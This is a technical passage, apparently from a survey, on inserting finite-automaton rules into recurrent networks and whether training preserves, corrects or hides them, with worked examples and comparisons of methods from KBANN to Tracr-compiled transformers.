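A rule can also be missing from the extracted automaton even when the network hasn't changed. Suppose the inserted version of the example has two rejecting states, D and E, where D goes to E on a 1 and E always goes to itself. Any string that reaches either state is rejected however it continues, so minimization merges the two. The extracted automaton then can't contain the rule "D on 1 goes to E", even if the network follows it perfectly.

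| Network | Rule | Its weights as inserted | In the extracted automaton | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W(D, C, 0) falls from 8 to 0 | C on 0 → D | no | yes | yes |
| W(C, B, 0) falls from 8 to 3 | C on 1 → A | yes | no | no |
| H = 5 throughout | all eight | yes | yes | not on some long strings |
| Two equivalent rejecting states | D on 1 → E | yes | no | yes |

The inserted transitions and the network's answers are more closely tied to each other than either is to the weights. The smallest automaton for a regular language is unique apart from the names of its states. So if the inserted automaton is already minimal, the network accepts exactly its language, and the extraction is exact, every inserted transition must reappear. Checks of the transitions and the answers can disagree only if one of these conditions fails or the check of the answers used too few strings.

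No similar guarantee covers the weights. Raising H from 8 to 10 throughout the example changes all 21 programmed weights and all five biases but leaves the automaton unchanged. Weight changes are therefore a poor measure of how many rules survived, though they can show where training made corrections.

### Matching states that have no names

The extraction procedure numbers states in the order it finds them, so the extracted automaton might contain "state 3 on 0 goes to state 4" where the inserted automaton has "C on 0 goes to D". Before comparing the two automata, someone has to decide which states correspond.

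The usual way to compare two automata is to run them side by side. Their start states form the first pair. From each pair, both automata read the same symbol, and the states they enter form the next pair. If both automata are minimal and accept the same language, each state is paired with exactly one state of the other automaton.

The procedure is less clear when a rule has changed. Suppose the inserted automaton had the false rule "D on 1 goes to A" and the extracted automaton, with states 1 to 4, is correct. The string 000 gives the pairs A–1, B–2, C–3 and D–4. If the next symbol is 1, the inserted automaton goes to A while the extracted one stays in state 4. But A is already paired with state 1, and A accepts while state 4 rejects. If the walk continues, it also pairs B and C with state 4, so one false rule looks like several.

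One way around this is to identify each state by the shortest string that reaches it. A is then the state reached by the empty string, B by 0, C by 00 and D by 000. This convention gives the sensible answer here, that seven transitions agree and one differs.

Matching works less well for the false rule "C on 0 goes to C". No string reaches D in that inserted automaton, so state 4 has no counterpart. The two transitions out of D cannot be matched to anything, even if their weights are still in the network.

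Another way to match states is by their neurons, because each inserted state began with its own neuron. If the neuron for C is high in some cell, that cell can be called C. This fails when training moves a state to a different pattern. In the network where W(D, C, 0) fell to zero, no neuron is high after 000, so matching by neurons would suggest that D had disappeared, even though matching by strings would show it intact.

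The choice of convention can even determine whether a false rule counts as corrected. Suppose training leaves "C on 0 goes to C" in the weights but makes C a rejecting state that the network enters only after three 0s, while some other pattern represents the state after 00. Someone who matches states by strings would conclude that the network has replaced the false rule with the right one, while someone who matches them by neurons would conclude that it has kept the rule and changed the meaning of C. The abstracts of the rule-revision papers don't describe how states were matched.

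### What the rule-revision experiments reported

In their main experiment, Omlin and Giles used a randomly generated regular grammar that they describe as non-trivial. A regular grammar is equivalent to a finite automaton, and its rules correspond to the automaton's transitions. Omlin and Giles knew the grammar, so they could tell which inserted rules were correct. They report that trained networks preserved the correct rules and could correct the incorrect ones.

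Omlin and Giles say in their 1994 technical report that they used the same encoding for rule correction as in their other work, so each inserted transition, right or wrong, needed at most three weights of size H.

The abstract of the 1996 paper omits most of the information needed to judge how strong the result is. It does not give the size of the automaton, the number of correct and incorrect rules, H, the number of runs, the training time or the extracted automata. The abstract of the 1993 article in *Connection Science* has no such figures either.

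Some of these omissions matter a good deal, because both H and the position of a false rule affect how hard the rule is to correct. The claim that networks "are able to" correct rules also gives no success rate, since a single success would make it true.

The two abstracts also define an incorrect rule differently. Omlin and Giles (1996) define it as one that does not belong to the randomly generated grammar, while Giles and Omlin (1993) define it as one that is inconsistent with the training data. A rule outside the grammar that no training string contradicts is therefore incorrect only under the 1996 definition.

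Under the 1993 definition, part of the result is almost automatic. If the inserted automaton misclassifies a training string, and the researchers then choose an extracted automaton that is consistent with the training strings, as in their other extraction experiments, the two must differ. The substantive findings would be that training reached a solution from a misleading start, and that it changed the false rule without also changing the correct ones.

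The 1996 definition is a harder test, because training can reliably correct a rule only if the strings contain evidence against it. With enough strings that are long enough, the two definitions give the same result. The number needed depends on the automaton, which is another reason the missing details matter.

### Whether the inserted rules did the work

A correct rule is consistent with the training strings, so a network that started from random weights might learn it too. Finding the rule in the extracted automaton therefore does not show that inserting it made any difference.

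Networks trained on random automata may learn the correct rules without insertion. In the ten-state extraction experiment, Omlin and Giles inserted no rules. With 1,000 training strings, the smallest automata they extracted were almost free of errors, so most of them must have contained all or nearly all of the correct transitions. Watrous and Kuhn also induced several small automata from examples alone. If the rule-revision networks had a similarly rich training set, they would probably have learned the preserved rules without insertion.

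The most useful control would be a group of networks with no inserted rules, trained on the same strings and put through the same extraction. If a given transition appeared in 19 of 20 automata with insertion, finding it in 18 of 20 without insertion would mean the inserted rule did little, while finding it in only 3 of 20 would mean the rule clearly mattered. The comparison should use several sizes of training set, because inserted rules can help most when there are too few strings to learn from alone. In the ten-state experiment, that threshold was somewhere around 300 strings.

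Large inserted weights give the network distinct states and carry error signals further back in time, and either effect could help training even if the rules were useless. A control using networks with the same number of large weights, arranged according to an unrelated automaton, would show how much of the benefit comes from the size of the weights and how much from the content of the rules.

Extracting an automaton before training would also help. When the inserted rules form a complete automaton, this checks that the extraction can find them. When they do not, the extracted automaton may omit a rule at first. Suppose the network contains only "C on 0 goes to D", with every bias at −4 and all other weights at zero. Every neuron goes low at the first symbol, and extraction gives a two-state automaton that accepts only the empty string. If the rule appears after training, the network has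 learned to reach C. "Preserved" is a slightly odd word for this, because the network did not follow the rule at the start.

The abstracts don't mention any of these checks on whether the rules survived. In 1992, Giles and Omlin compared training time and generalization, but a difference in training time doesn't show whether the rules survived, because two networks can learn at very different speeds and still end with the same automaton.

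The corrected rules are better evidence than the preserved ones. A network with a false rule starts with large weights that encode the wrong transition, so if it ends with the right one, the training strings must have overridden the insertion. Measuring how much false rules hinder training still requires a control without rules. If networks with false rules took ten times as long to train, or failed more often, someone unsure of a rule might do better to leave it out. The abstracts do not report whether false rules slowed training.

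### Rules that the training strings do not test

Suppose the training set contains every binary string of up to three symbols. There are 15 of them, and only 000 should be rejected. The correct automaton enters D only at the end of that string, so no training string involves a transition out of D.

An inserted automaton with the false rule "D on 1 goes to A" still classifies all 15 strings correctly. Training that stops once the network classifies every string correctly could therefore end before its first update, leaving the false rule unchanged.

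Training the network further on the same 15 strings would not help. Its outputs for accepted strings are about 0.98 instead of exactly 1, so gradient descent keeps making small adjustments. At H = 8, one pass through the strings slightly strengthens the error by raising W(S_0, D, 1), the weight that encodes the false verdict, by about 0.000026 times the learning rate. The change is tiny because it comes only from the leftover signal in D. A single presentation of 0001 would reduce the error by lowering the same weight about 570 times as much.

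An automaton with this mistake rejects only the strings that end in 000. It makes no errors on the training set but misclassifies 689 of the 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols, about a third.

The false rule "C on 0 goes to C" is different because the string 000 directly contradicts it. With this rule the automaton never reaches D, so it accepts every string. The first presentation of 000 lowers W(S_0, C, 0), the weight for the false verdict, by about 0.02 times the learning rate, which is several hundred times the drift in the previous case. Training should therefore make the network reject 000.

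But this may not restore the correct automaton. As with 0001 earlier, the last state the network enters doesn't affect the answer, so training barely corrects W(C, C, 0), which keeps the neuron for C high. The trained network would reject 000 with the neuron for C still high, and if another 1 followed, it would move from C to A and accept.

Whether the network accepts 0000 depends on how training divides the change among the verdict weight, the bias of S_0 and the free weight from S_0 to itself. If most of the change goes to the verdict weight, the network rejects 0000 as well. Its automaton then has the correct transition from C to D, but also a new false transition from D to A on a 1, which nobody inserted. Someone who checked only the original mistake would count this as a successful correction.

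These 15 strings leave much of the automaton undetermined. Any automaton that fits them needs at least four states, because the empty string, 0, 00 and 000 must each lead to a different state. If we call those states A, B, C and D, we can list every next state that would still fit the strings.

| Transition | Strings of up to 3 symbols | Up to 4 symbols | Up to 5 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on 0 | B | B | B |
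| A on 1 | A | A | A |
| B on 0 | C | C | C |
| B on 1 | A or B | A | A |
| C on 0 | D | D | D |
| C on 1 | A, B or C | A or B | A |
| D on 0 | any state | D | D |
| D on 1 | any state | D | D |
| Four-state automata that fit | 96 | 2 | 1 |

When the training set contains only strings of up to three symbols, 96 four-state automata classify every string correctly, and each accepts a different language. Adding the strings of four symbols leaves two of these automata. The incorrect one, in which state C goes to B on a 1, misclassifies only 00100, which has five symbols.

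The same gap in the data would allow a clean test of what insertion contributes. An experimenter could insert the correct rule "D on 1 goes to D" in one group of networks and the false rule "D on 1 goes to A" in another, leave a third without a rule for this transition, and train all three on the 15 strings. If the first two groups kept their inserted rules while the third gave mixed results, the inserted rules would have decided the outcome. With strings of up to five symbols, all three groups should learn the correct rule if training succeeds, and the comparison would measure how well the data can correct a false rule.

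Inserting a rule is most valuable when the training strings do not determine it, because the network has no other way to learn it. But the training error cannot reveal whether such a rule is false, so whoever inserts it has to check it by other means or add strings that test it.

### What the smallest consistent automaton can hide

Omlin and Giles choose the smallest consistent automaton, but that criterion cannot distinguish between the 96 candidates above, because all of them have four states and fit the data equally well. The automaton extracted depends on the network and on how its activations are partitioned.

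The choice can also hide the loss of a rule. In the network with H = 5, extraction with q = 2 finds "D on 1 goes to D" because the search tries only one 1 after 000. The rule therefore appears preserved in the extracted automaton, although the network follows it exactly for only four consecutive 1s.

Extracting an automaton from the trained network can also hide a rule that survived. A coarse partition may put two of the network's states in one cell. If no training string depends on the difference between them, the resulting automaton is still consistent with the training strings, and the search for a finer partition ends. A transition that distinguished the two states is then missing from the automaton, although the network still follows it.

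A surviving false rule is hardest to notice when the network has not learned all its training strings. An automaton that reproduced the network's errors would be inconsistent with those strings, so the selection rule would discard it and try another partition. If a later automaton happened to fit every string, the comparison would show the false rule as corrected even though the network still followed it.

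Vahed and Omlin (2004), in *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that limits on the number of clusters or on the search in methods of this kind can reduce fidelity, perhaps even on the training set. They propose inferring the automaton only from the network's inputs and outputs, with a polynomial-time symbolic learning algorithm. An automaton inferred this way does not show which neurons were high in each state, so its states have to be matched to the inserted ones using strings.

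A single rule can also be tested without extracting anything from the network. To test "D on 1 goes to D", one can feed the network the string 000, which brings it to D, and then a 1, which makes the transition. If the other rules are intact, three continuations are then enough to identify the state it has entered.

| State after 0001 | 0001 | 00010 | 000100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | accept | accept | accept |
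| B | accept | accept | reject |
| C | accept | reject | reject |
| D | reject | reject | reject |

The same three endings work for every transition in the example. Testing all eight transitions takes 18 different strings, the longest with six symbols. Such short strings can miss a rule that fails only after leftover signals have built up. Longer routes to the same transition, such as 000 followed by several 1s, would test whether the network still follows the rule later in a string.

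## Other ways to hold a rule in place during training

Omlin and Giles left every weight free to change, so gradient descent could alter an inserted rule whenever that reduced the training error. Other researchers restricted the weights, pushed the network's states towards exact values, or rewrote the rules after a round of training. The false rule "D on 1 goes to A" is a useful test case for these methods. Training on a string such as 0001 should correct it, but a mislabelled string should not remove a correct rule just as easily.

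### Rules as starting weights

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) for feedforward networks. KBANN turns a set of if-then rules into a network with one neuron for each proposition. A neuron's weights and bias make it active only when the conditions of its rule hold. For example, a rule with three conditions could use a weight of 4 from each condition and a bias of −10. If all three conditions hold, the neuron's net input is 2 and its output is 0.88. If one doesn't hold, the net input is −2 and the output is 0.12. KBANN then adds weak links from inputs that the rules do not mention, and backpropagation trains all the weights.

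Training can therefore rewrite any rule. *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement* (Mooney and Shavlik, 2021) describes how backpropagation can add a condition by strengthening a weak link, or in effect remove one by pushing its weight towards zero. If one of the three weights above falls to 0 but the bias stays at −10, the net input never exceeds −2 and the whole rule stops working. If the bias also rises to −6, the neuron needs only the other two conditions to respond, so the rule becomes more general.

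On an early gene-finding problem, this approach halved the error rate. In *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, Shavlik (1994) reports Towell's finding that KBANN networks were good at dropping irrelevant parts of a rule set but handled incomplete rule sets poorly. Learning a missing rule may require neurons that the network built from the existing rules lacks, and Opitz and Shavlik later wrote an algorithm that adds them during training.

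Maclin and Shavlik (1993), in *Using Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Improve Algorithms*, extended KBANN to automata. Their system, Finite-State KBANN, copies the network's last output back to its input as the current state. Hidden neurons combine this state with the new input according to the rules.

They tested the system on protein folding, where the task was to predict whether each amino acid in a protein's chain belongs to a helix, a strand or a coil (anything else). The rules came from the Chou-Fasman algorithm, a widely used method that finds likely helices and strands and extends them along the chain. In the algorithm's automaton form, the state is the last prediction. For instance, one rule leads from helix to coil if the nearby amino acids match a pattern that breaks helices.

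The data contained 21,623 amino acids from 106 proteins. Maclin and Shavlik split the proteins into training and test sets in ten ways and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of amino acids that each method classified correctly.

| Method | All | Helix | Strand | Coil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chou-Fasman rules, no learning | 57.3 | 31.7 | 36.9 | 76.1 |
| Standard network | 61.8 | 43.6 | 18.6 | 86.3 |
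| Standard network with its last output fed back | 61.7 | 39.2 | 24.2 | 86.0 |
| Finite-State KBANN | 63.4 | 45.9 | 35.1 | 81.9 |

The overall gain of 1.6 percentage points over the standard network is small but statistically significant. Always predicting "coil" would score about 54.5 per cent, so a network can raise its overall accuracy by neglecting strands. On strands, the network with inserted rules did almost twice as well as the standard one. Feeding back the last output without inserting rules did not improve overall accuracy, so the feedback alone doesn't explain the gain.

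The strand results also suggest that some of the inserted knowledge survived training, since the trained network found strands about as often as the original algorithm did. But training evidently changed how far the network extended a strand. Its predicted strands averaged 3.8 amino acids, compared with 6.0 for the original algorithm and 5.0 in the real proteins. The experiment can't show which rules changed, because Maclin and Shavlik left the extraction of a refined automaton to future work. The rules also determined the network's neurons and connections, and separating the benefit of that structure from the benefit of the starting weights would have required a comparison with a network that had the same connections but random weights.

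Unlike in Omlin and Giles's training, the network received a correct answer for every amino acid, so the error signal rarely had to travel far to reach a faulty rule. Rules helped with 10, 25, 50 and 85 training proteins, but the gain with 10 was not very large. Maclin and Shavlik's explanation is that a handful of proteins may contain many helices and almost no strands, and that learning from such a skewed set can pull the network away from rules that were right for proteins in general.

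### Regular expressions as starting weights

Mooney and Shavlik concede that this line of research had less lasting impact than some other work from the 1990s. Researchers later returned to the idea in language processing, where people often write classification rules as regular expressions. These are search patterns such as "the word *flights*, then any words, then the word *from*", and every regular expression has an equivalent finite automaton.

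In *Cold-Start and Interpretability* (2020), Jiang and colleagues converted such patterns into recurrent networks that gradient descent can train further. An automaton that reads words needs a table with an entry for each combination of word, current state and next state. With 10,000 words and 50 states, that is 25 million entries. Jiang and colleagues approximated the table with a product of three much smaller matrices, one for the words and two for the states. The resulting network is close to the second-order network in the example, but it reads words instead of 0 and 1.

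The network can classify text according to the patterns before any training. Jiang and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed earlier neural methods when there were few or no labelled examples, and remained competitive when there were many. In 2021, Jiang and other colleagues extended the method to slot filling, which labels individual words in a sentence, such as the destination in a flight request.

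In the full table, each rule has its own entry, so training can change one transition without directly changing another. When the table is compressed into smaller matrices, every transition depends on numbers it shares with others, so correcting one rule can alter rules that were already right. Jiang and colleagues found that a trained network often remained interpretable and could be converted back into regular expressions. These can be compared with the original patterns to see what happened to each one, but a network can yield readable patterns without having kept the original ones.

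### Keeping the weights inside a region

Paolo Frasconi, Marco Gori, Marco Maggini and Giovanni Soda, at the University of Florence, looked for a stronger guarantee while building knowledge about words into speech recognition networks. Their 1995 paper, *Unified integration of explicit knowledge and learning by example in recurrent networks*, uses linear programming to write automaton rules into the connections. Linear programming finds numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. It suits this task because "this neuron must go high in this situation" is a linear inequality in the neuron's weights.

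Such inequalities usually have many solutions, and training can be confined to the set of those solutions. *Recurrent neural networks and prior knowledge for sequence processing* (Frasconi, Gori and Soda, 1995) presents algorithms that produce both a network and a feasible region for its weights. Learning preserves the inserted rules as long as the weights stay inside that region.

Frasconi, Gori and colleagues (1996), in *Representation of Finite State Automata in Recurrent Radial Basis Function Networks*, give inequalities of this kind for a related design. One layer of neurons detects pairs of state and symbol, and a second layer contains the state neurons. Each state neuron has to go high if any of the pairs that lead to its state is present. In the example automaton, three pairs lead to A, because A, B and C all go there on a 1. Suppose a low signal must stay below 0.1 and a high one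 above 0.9, and no other pairs connect to the neuron for A. Its bias b and its three weights then have to satisfy

b + 0.1(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) ≤ −2.2 and b + 0.9w_j ≥ 2.2 for each of the three weights.

Weights of 9 with a bias of −5 meet these conditions, as do weights of 12 with a bias of −6. Training can move between such settings without affecting the transitions. Frasconi and colleagues prove that if every neuron meets its conditions and the network starts with clear signals, the signals stay clear for strings of any length. The proof therefore also covers the trained network, provided that training keeps the weights and biases within the conditions. The theorem of Omlin and Giles assumes weights of exactly +H or −H, so it does not cover a network whose weights have moved away from those values during training.

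The same boundary makes a false rule permanent. If someone inserts "D on 1 goes to A", the neuron for A gets a fourth weight, which must satisfy b + 0.9w₄ ≥ 2.2. Correcting the rule would require b + w₄ to be negative. No positive weight meets both conditions, so the network will go to A however many times the training set repeats 0001.

Freezing the programmed weights and training only the others does not protect the rules in a second-order network. Suppose all 21 programmed weights and all five biases of the example stay fixed at H = 8, and training lowers one free weight to −8, the one from the response neuron to the neuron for C on symbol 0. In state B the response neuron is high, because B accepts. When a 0 arrives, the neuron for C receives about +8 from B and −8 from the response neuron, and the bias keeps it low. The network never enters C, so it wrongly rejects 001. A frozen rule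 is safe only if the free weights are also limited, for example by the bound W that Omlin and Giles calculated for random starting weights.

### The cost in neurons, and a second network for exceptions

The Florence group's first-order design needs many more neurons than the second-order one. It encodes the automaton's states so that the patterns for successive states differ in a single neuron, which requires extra states. It also uses three feedforward layers to compute the transitions. For n states and m symbols, Omlin and Giles give upper bounds of 2mn − m + 3n neurons and m(n² + m + 5n − 5) + 6n weights.

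| Automaton | First-order: neurons | First-order: weights | Second-order: neurons | Second-order: programmed weights | Second-order: all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 states, 2 symbols | 26 | 90 | 5 | at most 24 | 50 |
| 100 states, 2 symbols | 698 | 21,594 | 101 | at most 600 | 20,402 |

For 100 states, the first-order network needs about seven times as many neurons as the second-order network. If no training follows, the second-order network needs only its 600 programmed weights and its biases, but if it keeps all its free weights for learning, the two networks have about the same number of weights. The figures for the first-order design are upper limits, and a particular automaton may need a smaller network.

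The two groups also wanted different things from a transition. In the Florence design, a transition usually takes several time steps, and the weight from a state neuron to itself helps control how many. This is useful in speech, where the same sound may be short or long. It is less suitable for the language without 000, where a string may contain two 0s in a row but not three.

In the early speech networks, the order of the states stayed fixed. The designer specified every transition except the self-loops, and training could adjust only how long each transition took. Frasconi and colleagues later called this the model's main limitation, since training could not discover a missing transition. The early versions also excluded automata with cycles other than self-loops, so they could not have represented the example automaton, which can go from A to B and back.

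The group added a separate learned network to handle what the rules left out. *An unified approach for integrating explicit knowledge and learning by example* (Gori, Maggini, Frasconi and Soda, 1991) describes one subnet that contains the explicit knowledge, another that learns to deal with uncertain information, and a third that combines their outputs. The group tested this design on isolated words, but the abstracts call the results preliminary and give no figures.

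With two subnets, a rule can remain intact without determining the system's answers. Suppose the rule subnet contains the false rule and contributes +4 to the final decision on 0001, in favour of accepting. If the learned subnet contributes −6, the system correctly rejects the string, but an inspection of the rule subnet would still find the false rule intact. The learned subnet can also outweigh a correct rule if it learns a spurious pattern. One therefore has to test the combined system to find out whether a rule still determines its answers.

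### Forcing states to be discrete

Some methods protect the network's states but let its transitions change. Leftover signals between high and low make a network drift on long strings, so a method that removes them prevents one kind of failure in a correct rule.

Frasconi and colleagues did this in 1996 with a penalty. For every state neuron and every step of a training string, they add

max{0, (S − 0.1)(0.9 − S)}

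to the training error, where S is the neuron's output. An output of 0.5 costs 0.16, and any output below 0.1 or above 0.9 costs nothing. The penalty has little weight at first and becomes important only once the network classifies the training strings well, because an early penalty could fix the states before the network has found useful ones.

Frasconi and colleagues inserted no transitions in this experiment. The only prior knowledge was that the network should behave like some automaton. They fixed the weights of the neurons that detect pairs of state and symbol and trained the rest on Tomita's seven languages. For each language, they trained four networks, with five to eight state neurons, on Tomita's original strings. The language without 000 had only 19 training strings. All the networks learned to classify their training strings, but some could not also satisfy the penalty, and Frasconi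 and colleagues stopped training those after a fixed number of passes.

Even a penalty of zero guarantees clear states only for the training strings, so it doesn't replace the weight inequalities, which hold for strings of any length. The penalty also doesn't distinguish true rules from false ones. A network that contains the false rule "D on 1 goes to A" at H = 8 has outputs very close to 0 and 1, so its penalty is zero.

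Zheng Zeng, Rodney Goodman and Padhraic Smyth (1993) took a more direct approach in *Learning Finite State Machines with Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*. Their second-order network rounds each state neuron's output to one of two values before feeding it back, so no deviation from those values carries over to the next step. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop gradient descent. Zeng and colleagues therefore round the signals when the network reads a string but use the slope of the smooth logistic function to calculate the weight changes. They report that their networks learned automata about as well as ordinary second-order networks, without becoming unstable on long strings. Frasconi and colleagues note that the method requires more computation and that its weight changes no longer follow the true gradient of the error.

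Rounding the outputs to exactly 0 or 1 would remove the need for a large H in the example. Any positive H would then give the next state a net input of +H/2 and leave the other states at −H/2 or lower. The network with H = 5, which wrongly rejects 00100100100 after its signals blur, would classify every string correctly.

Training could still remove a rule from such a network, and the loss would be sudden. With a bias of −4, the weight from B to C could fall from 8 to 4.1 without affecting the network's behaviour, but at 3.9 the transition would disappear. In a network with logistic neurons, the signal for C would weaken gradually, which might serve as a warning.

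Sreerupa Das and Michael Mozer (1994) let the network find its own discrete states. Their method assumes that the true state is one of a limited set and that errors in the weights have added noise to it. During training, a clustering procedure replaces the noisy state with the most probable clean one. They report a significant improvement in generalization over earlier networks. However, the method depends on an assumption about the number of states. Too few clusters could merge two states that a rule needs to keep apart, such as B and C in the example, and the network would then miscount the 0s.

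### Writing the extracted rules back in

Omlin and Giles suggested repairing a network by extracting its automaton and inserting that automaton as rules into a new network. This would undo several kinds of damage. If training has blurred the states but extraction still finds the correct automaton, as in the example with H = 5, a new network with a larger H will follow that automaton reliably. If training has moved state D from its own neuron to a pattern in which every neuron is low, reinsertion gives D its own neuron again. Shavlik considers this correspondence between neurons and names important because rules extracted from a network are hard to read if the meanings of its neurons have changed.

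However, reinsertion can also undo progress, because it works like rounding. Suppose training has begun to correct the false rule "D on 1 goes to A" and has lowered the weight behind the rule's wrong output from 8 to 5. The response neuron still accepts 0001, with an output of about 0.7, so the extracted automaton contains the false rule and reinsertion puts the weight back to 8. If training had lowered the weight to 3, the network would reject 0001, and extraction would preserve the correction.

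The cycle can also stop too early. A new network that follows an automaton consistent with the training strings makes no mistakes on them, so further training on those strings has almost nothing to correct. In the ten-state experiment with 300 training strings, reinserting the smallest automata could have reduced the networks' errors to the automata's level, but reducing them further would have required new strings.

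In *The Connectionist Scientist Game*, Clayton McMillan, Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky describe RuleNet, a network that learns to turn one string of symbols into another. They extracted condition-action rules from its weights, put them back in and continued training, repeating the cycle until the rules described the task adequately. They could extract rules before the network had mastered the task, so each new round had errors left to correct.

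Shavlik reports that McMillan and colleagues also constrained the weight changes in RuleNet so that the network kept a symbolic meaning, and that they extracted rules by moving each trained neuron to the nearest valid one. They report that RuleNet performed far better than a variety of alternative architectures, but the abstract includes no figures and no record of individual rules from one round to the next. The method also relies on the limited form of string-to-string tasks. If a regularity does not fit the permitted form of rule, there is no valid neuron nearby and extraction will distort it.

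### Programs compiled into transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can also start from a hand-written program. Lindner and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that translates programs in a small language named RASP into transformer weights. They wanted to produce networks whose workings are known exactly, so that researchers could test interpretability methods on them. They did not aim to give a model rules that would last through further training.

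In one relevant experiment, however, Lindner and colleagues froze a compiled network's weights and trained only a projection that squeezes its internal space into fewer dimensions. They wanted to compress the network because compiled networks are wasteful, giving each variable in the program its own directions in that space. For a program that computes fractions, the compressed network's intermediate results stayed close to the original's. For a sorting program, the compressed network reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its intermediate results differed clearly from the original's. Training had changed how the network represented the sorting computation, even though the compiled weights were frozen.

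In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained Tracr-compiled transformers further and checked whether the original capabilities survived. They used probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can read information from a network's activations, and pruning, which removes parts of the network to see whether an earlier behaviour returns. Across their synthetic tasks, further training rarely altered the underlying capabilities. It typically added a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper, that made a capability appear to have changed. Howe's linear recurrent networks likewise retained an inserted solution after training but no longer behaved according to it, much as happened when two subnets were combined.

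### How much evidence should overturn a rule

Between leaving the weights free and confining them to a region, there is a compromise in which the weights can move but something pulls them back. Many networks use weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero during training. This is dangerous for an inserted rule that no training string tests. If every update shrinks the weights and biases by 0.1 per cent, an H of 8 falls to 4 in about 700 updates, and the network can no longer hold its states. Shavlik recommends, following a suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton and work by Tresp and colleagues, that the weights of a network with inserted rules should decay towards their initial values instead. The quantity to minimize becomes

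E + (λ/2) Σ (w − w₀)²,

where E is the ordinary error, w₀ is a weight's starting value and λ is the strength of the pull.

An example shows what λ controls. Suppose the network contains the rule "D on 1 goes to A" at H = 8, and one training string, 0001, contradicts it. For simplicity, assume that the signal from D is exactly 1 and that only the weight for the false verdict changes. This weight stops changing when the push from the error equals the pull towards 8.

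| λ | Final output for 0001 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 | reject (correct) |
| 0.03 | 0.49 | reject (correct) |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | accept (wrong) |

If λ exceeds 1/32, or about 0.031, a single contradicting string cannot correct the verdict. Two such strings would raise the limit to 1/16, so λ in effect sets how many strings it takes to overturn a rule.

A correct rule is as easy to overturn as a false one. Suppose the inserted rule is the correct "C on 1 goes to A", and someone has mislabelled 001 as a string to reject. If no other training string ends with this transition, the calculation is the same as for the false rule. Gradient descent can't distinguish the two cases, so any λ that would have let 0001 correct the false rule also lets the mislabelled 001 overturn the true one.

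The other methods strike the same bargain in different places:

| Method | Effect of strings that contradict a rule | What the method gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Rules as starting weights | They can change it | Any assurance that a correct rule survives |
| Weights confined to a region | None on the rule | The ability to correct a false rule |
| Separate learned subnet | They can overrule it from outside | A close link between the stored rule and the answers |
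| Discrete states | They can change it, often suddenly | Smooth training, or a free choice of states |
| Extraction and reinsertion | They change it only if the change appears in the extracted rules | Partial corrections |
| Decay towards the initial weights | They change it if there are enough of them | A single setting that suits both true and false rules |

Different rules can be treated differently. Someone who is sure of the three transitions from A to D but doubts what happens after D could confine the weights for those three transitions to a region and give the later ones a small λ. The free weights would still need limits, or they could override the protected rules. This approach requires knowing in advance which rules to protect, which cannot be learned from the training strings for transitions they never test.
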